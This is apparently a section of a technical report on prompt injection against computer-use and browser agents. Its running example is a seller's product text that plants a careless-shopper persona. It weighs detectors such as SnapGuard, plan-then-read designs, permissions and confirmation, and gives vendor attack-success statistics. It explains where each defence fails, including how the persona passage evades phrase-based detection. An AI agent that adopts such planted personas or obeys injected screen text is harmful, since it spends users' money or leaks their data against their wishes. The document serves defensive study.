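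| Cheapest pair comes from a seller with no reviews | Chooses as it would without the passage | Buys if the text says so | Buys more often than without the passage |
| Hotel booking after the shop page has gone | Same terms as usual | Same terms as usual | Picks a non-refundable room more often |

The hotel is the most informative test because the product description doesn't mention hotels. But if the agent's behavior doesn't change there, it could still have changed in the shop, since the character may fade once the page has left the agent's input.

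The experiment would need several versions of the page. A neutral passage as long as the character description would show whether extra text alone distracts the agent, as any picture seems to have distracted Pixtral. A passage describing a cautious bargain hunter should make the agent more careful. If both characters make it careless, the cause is probably distraction. A direct command to skip the ratings would show how much more an attacker gains by asking outright than by planting a character.

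Another version of the experiment would put the character in the system prompt. If the agent still shops carefully when its operator tells it to be reckless, a stranger's product description is unlikely to make it reckless. Researchers could also change the story, for example from a gift for a friend to glasses needed for driving, to see whether the character still affects what the agent does.

Researchers would have to judge the result from the log of clicks and purchases, not from the agent's explanation, because Gemini's reasoning often dismissed the symbols that influenced it. They would also need many runs. If an agent normally skips the ratings in 10% of purchases and the character raises this to 20%, it takes about 200 runs with the character and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulated shop makes that many runs practical. It also lets researchers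 measure harm by counting how often the agent pays more than the user allowed or buys glasses that never arrive.

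## Why screen content is hard to separate from instructions, and what defences achieve

The seller's passage about a reckless bargain hunter reaches the agent in the same screenshot as the price, the basket button and any other windows the user has open. The screenshot doesn't record who wrote each part. Such a record might help the agent use the price and ignore the character, but even with a perfect one, the agent would still have to work out which words it should obey.

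### One picture from many authors

Display software builds the screen from pictures that several programs supply. Write $u$ for the user's own windows, $b$ for trusted interface text such as the operating system's dialogues, and $w$ for material from strangers. The agent receives only the result, $s = D(u, b, w)$, and different ingredients can produce the same picture. In the earlier notation for an agent's loop, leaving out the resizing,

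$$D(u, b, w) = D(u', b', w') \;\Rightarrow\; f(p, s, H) = f(p, s', H)$$

If a web page copies a system warning pixel for pixel, an agent has to treat the copy as it would the original with the same request $p$ and history $H$, so more training can't teach it to tell them apart.

Fake system dialogues are rarely perfect copies, so an agent can look for clues. A page can normally draw only inside the browser window, so a fake dialogue disappears when the agent switches to another tab, while a real one usually stays. The operating system also keeps a list of open windows and the programs that own them, which the agent's software could pass to the model with the screenshot. The model could use that list to detect the fake dialogue but not the bargain hunter, because the whole shop page, including the sellers' text, belongs to the browser.

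Agents can't ignore all instructions on the screen. "Enter a valid postcode" comes from the website rather than the user, but an agent that ignores it can't complete the checkout. Cao and colleagues define a malicious task as one that the user's request does not imply. Under this definition, wording alone doesn't make an instruction malicious. "Upload your latest bank statement" is an attack if the agent is buying glasses but an ordinary step if it is applying for a mortgage.

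A few examples show how much a reliable label of authorship would achieve.

| Text on the screen | Author | What the agent should do | Does knowing the author settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setup guide that the user asked the agent to follow | A stranger | Follow the steps that the setup needs | No |
| A system dialogue that offers to delete old files | The operating system | Leave the choice to the user | No |
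| A copy of that dialogue on a web page | A stranger | Ignore it | Yes |
| "Enter a valid postcode" at the checkout | The shop | Correct the postcode | No |

Knowing who wrote the text would settle only the case of the forgery. The genuine dialogue comes from one of the most trusted programs on the machine, but the user asked for glasses, not disk cleanup. The guide was written by a stranger, to whom the user has given some authority. If its ninth step is to switch off the virus scanner, that might be legitimate, since some legitimate installers require this, or an attacker might have edited the guide. Knowing the author doesn't tell the agent how far the user's trust extends, so the agent has to judge what the user would want, or ask.

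A guide written for AI assistants may open by giving its reader a role, such as a cautious administrator. If the user asked the agent to follow the guide, adopting that role isn't persona injection, since the user plausibly wanted it. The same sentence in a product review would be persona injection. Software that deleted every role description from the screen would therefore sometimes delete legitimate ones.

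### What page code adds

Agents that read a page's code recover some of the missing information about where its content came from. The code arranges the page as nested elements, and an advertisement often sits in a frame whose code includes the address of the server it came from. The shop may also have labelled some elements as reviews and others as form fields. Software could use this information to remove every frame from an advertising server before the model reads the page.

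But a web address doesn't show who wrote the content its server delivers. The shop's server delivers sellers' descriptions and customers' reviews, so the bargain hunter persona appears to come from the shop. The page code also doesn't show who wrote the words inside a photograph, and many desktop programs have no page code at all.

Reading a page's code also exposes an agent to new attacks. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes among its test cases an attack called EIA, which puts commands in page elements that people can't see to make an agent leak private data. Access to the marks of origin did not protect the browser-use agents in VPI-Bench, though the agents may have ignored the marks.

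### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to rank its sources by authority. The operator's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, and last anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or a screenshot. Developers combine a legitimate request with a conflicting instruction in lower-ranked material, and reward the model for responding as it would have without that instruction.

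Ranking sources by trust works best when the software marks where each source begins and ends, as chat software does for messages. A screenshot arrives as one item, so everything in it gets the same low rank, and the user's own notes on the desktop rank no higher than an advertisement. The model still has to act on some low-ranked text, such as the postcode message. The ranking makes the model more suspicious of such text but doesn't block injected instructions, so the model must still judge what to follow.

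Tests of models without added safeguards come closest to measuring what training achieves, though the results also reflect general improvements in the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks in computer use succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, compared with 7.14% for Claude Opus 4.8, released about two months earlier. In VPI-Bench, adding a warning to the prompt brought no consistent improvement.

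Training might do more against a planted persona than the other defences, because it affects how the model interprets what it reads as well as which actions it may take. If the training examples included passages that assign a role, a model could learn to read "assistants who shop here never fuss over ratings" as information about the seller.

A model that ranks every instruction correctly could still drift towards the tone of the content around it, because content may change a model's persona without containing an instruction. The PHISH attack shifted models' personality scores using only a series of questionnaire answers, and pictures of hearts changed how models wrote programs.

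### Inspecting every screenshot

A detector examines the screen before the agent acts on it. Compressing the image can weaken a perturbation, but text remains readable. The audio defence that blocks a second speaker works by comparing voices, so it doesn't apply to screenshots. A screenshot detector has to rely on the page's appearance and text.

Du and colleagues posted SnapGuard in April 2026. It needs no large model and makes two checks. The visual check measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot. With $\nabla x$ for the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, it computes the variance

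$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla x\|^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla x\|\big]\big)^2$$

and raises an alarm if the result falls below 4,450. Ordinary pages mix photographs, text and blank areas, so they score high. The two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000, and the two hostile ones 457 and 2,672. The researchers' explanation is that hostile content tends to smooth out local detail. A plain login form is also smooth, however, and a forger could add a textured background.

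SnapGuard's other check reads the words. Attackers may hide text in near-white letters on a white background, so SnapGuard inverts the brightest areas, runs text recognition on the original and the inverted version, and combines the results. It then searches the text for prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and orders to override the task.

The paper compares SnapGuard with GPT-4o prompted to look for injections. The first eight rows give the share of attacks each detected.

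| Test | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, computer-use cases | 81% | 93% |
| VPI-Bench, browser-use cases | 82% | 89% |
| Other hostile pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Hostile posts on public sites (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
| Hidden page elements (EIA) | 80% | 80% |
| Altered page colours (WebInject) | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product images, embedded-image version | 75% | 4% |
| Altered product images, screenshot version | 13% | 0% |
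| False alarms on harmless embedded images | 4% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |
| Time per image | 1.81 s | 14.50 s |

On average, SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks with a 9% false alarm rate, and GPT-4o detected 55% with a 0% rate. The researchers emphasise F1, a score that balances missed attacks against false alarms, on which SnapGuard scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.71. That small lead comes entirely from attacks that alter pixels. GPT-4o did as well or better on all five kinds of attack in the upper rows, where its false alarm rate was 0% to the nearest per cent. SnapGuard's clearest advantage on those five is speed.

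SnapGuard flagged 13% of whole screenshots containing altered product images and 14% of harmless ones, so its alarms did not help detect this attack.

About 70% of the test images were hostile, far more than in ordinary use. If only one screenshot in 1,000 were hostile, then in 100,000 screenshots SnapGuard would catch about 66 of the 100 attacks and raise about 14,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 200 would be real.

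Neither check is likely to detect the bargain hunter passage, which is ordinary text in a product description and contains no request for a click, a password, a link or a change of task. SnapGuard depends heavily on its phrase patterns. When the researchers replaced them with a small language model, detection fell from 66% to 37% and false alarms doubled. A developer could instead prompt a large model to look for passages that describe how AI assistants behave. That would catch the bargain hunter passage, but it would also flag many harmless articles and advertisements about chatbots.

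### Fixing the plan before reading the page

Another approach accepts that the model may believe what it reads and limits what that belief can change. A planner that sees only the user's request writes the whole procedure in advance. A separate reader then looks at the pages and returns only the values that the procedure needs:

$$\pi = g(p), \qquad z_t = e(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_t(z_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the plan, $g$ the planner, $e$ the reader, and $z_t$ a value of a fixed type, such as a price. Strangers can influence $z_t$ but cannot add a step to the plan. For the glasses, the plan might be to collect the price and rating of the first 20 results, discard any below four stars, put the cheapest of the rest in the basket and stop. A pop-up with an instruction to upload a bank file would have no effect, because no step in the plan uploads files.

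Screens make this defence harder to apply. Ordinary software can get a price through a shop's programming interface, but a computer-use agent has to find the basket button in a picture, and the model reading the screen returns a position to click. A wrong position is enough for an attack such as WebInject or MIRAGE, which plants a single action. The plan also has to anticipate cookie notices, sold-out products and failed payments. If the planner revises the plan after looking at the page, strangers can influence it again through the page's content. Some requests, such as "do what my landlord's email asks", can't be planned in advance.

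A fixed plan protects well against an injected character wherever it spells out the checks. Ordinary software compares the ratings, so a reckless reader can't skip the comparison, though it could still misreport the ratings. If each page gets a fresh reader, the bargain hunter character also can't carry over from the shop to the hotel booking. The protection is weaker for matters of taste. If the user wants a pair that suits a round face, the reader has to choose among the listings, and a character could influence that choice without breaking any rule of the plan.

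### Permissions and confirmation

Anthropic points out in a post on browser defences that browser agents are worth hijacking partly because they can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An operator can take away whatever a task doesn't need. A shopping agent might have no access to the user's files, a login for only one shop and a payment card with a £50 limit. Unlike a detector, these limits work even if nobody recognises the attack.

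They also limit the damage a character can do, but they don't prevent damage within that limit. A reckless agent can still spend £28 on glasses from a seller with no reviews, because the user gave it permission to buy glasses.

Asking the user before each payment has the same gap. The user sees a question about buying glasses for £28, which matches the request, and nothing shows that the agent skipped the reviews. If the agent writes the question, its enthusiastic wording may make the purchase sound better. The confirmation would be more useful if ordinary software copied the seller's rating, the number of reviews and the return terms into it from the order page. The user could then notice a poor choice without suspecting a hidden cause. But each extra question makes people more likely to approve by habit.

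Anthropic offers a partly automatic alternative called auto mode. Probes check incoming content for anything that resembles an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous. The company argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. This reasoning works for an injected command to send out private files, because both the text and the action may look wrong. In the bargain hunter example, neither the text nor the purchase looks dangerous, so both layers would probably miss the attack for the same reason.

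### What developers have measured

The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, gives separate results for agents that operate a graphical screen and agents that work in a browser. For computer use, Anthropic ran Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and had optimised its attacks on those same scenarios. The browser test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Its attacks came from professional testers and reached the agent through screenshots or page text.

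Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, for models using extended thinking.

| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes on | Browser use, no safeguards | Browser use, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
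| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

A model's resistance to attacks in computer use is a poor predictor of its resistance in the browser. Mythos 5 was almost as hard to hijack as Opus 5 in computer use, but nearly a third of the browser attacks on it succeeded when it had no safeguards.

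The Decoder reported the zeros under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in an article that also recalls OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The evidence is good but supports a narrower claim than the headline. No successes in 1,290 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.23%, even if the attempts were independent. The result also applies only with auto mode on. Users of Claude Cowork, the product tested, always have the probes, but those who don't use auto mode lack the second layer, and the browser results don't cover the probes alone. The results also don't include how often auto mode stops harmless work.

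Anthropic's earlier browser test, from November 2025, used a different attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

The Opus 5 card compares developers on a benchmark from Gray Swan, government institutes and several AI companies. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, other tool use and graphical screens.

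| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, though it tested its own models without safeguards and the others through public services that may have had safeguards. A combined score can also hide a weakness with screens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use.

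Other developers have published much less about injection testing than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models. It found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four types of agent task, OpenAI for one (connectors, which link a model to outside services) and Google for none.

The July figures describe a recent model but not the newest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's in every injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. An older model may also answer requests sent to a newer one. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that a safety classifier can pass a request to Opus 4.8, and that its injection tests include this fallback.

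All these tests count harmful acts. The attack goals in the Gray Swan benchmark are leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system and making unintended payments. An agent that adopted an injected persona and shopped carelessly would pass unless it did one of these things.

### From one exposure to many

A small success rate adds up over repeated exposures. If each hostile page succeeds with probability $p$ and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ exposures is

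$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each exposure has a 1% chance of success and exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 exposures is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Independence is a strong assumption, but it can be checked against published results. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the others from the Opus 5 card.

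| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by more as the attempts mount up, because some scenarios break easily and others hardly ever do. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $m$ scenarios, then

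$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

Opus 5 in computer use is an extreme case. Its 0.54% success rate represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where the rate was therefore about 7.5%. Applied to the average, the formula predicts that 24% of users would experience at least one successful attack in 50 attempts. Calculated separately for each scenario, the figure is about 98% for the weak scenario and close to zero for the other 13, or 7% overall. An attacker who found the weak scenario would concentrate on it, so the lower average is little reassurance for users whose tasks resemble it.

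Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection by trying repeatedly. This reasoning applies less to a publicly sold product, because an attacker can buy it and test attacks in private.

False alarms follow the same formula. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless screenshots would interrupt about 63% of tasks that take 100 screenshots. At SnapGuard's false alarm rate of 14%, it would interrupt 78% of tasks that take only ten. To interrupt just one in 20 of the 100-screenshot tasks, a detector would need a rate of about one false alarm in 1,950 screenshots. The assumption that errors are independent fails here too. An agent may take a dozen nearly identical screenshots of one page, and a detector that wrongly flags the first will probably flag the rest, so false alarms would interrupt fewer tasks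 than the formula predicts but would interrupt some of them many times.

The formula doesn't suit a planted character, which may have no single moment of success. If a careless character raised the share of bad purchases from 10% to 12%, 50 purchases would include one more bad purchase on average, and nobody reviewing the orders could tell which one the character had caused.
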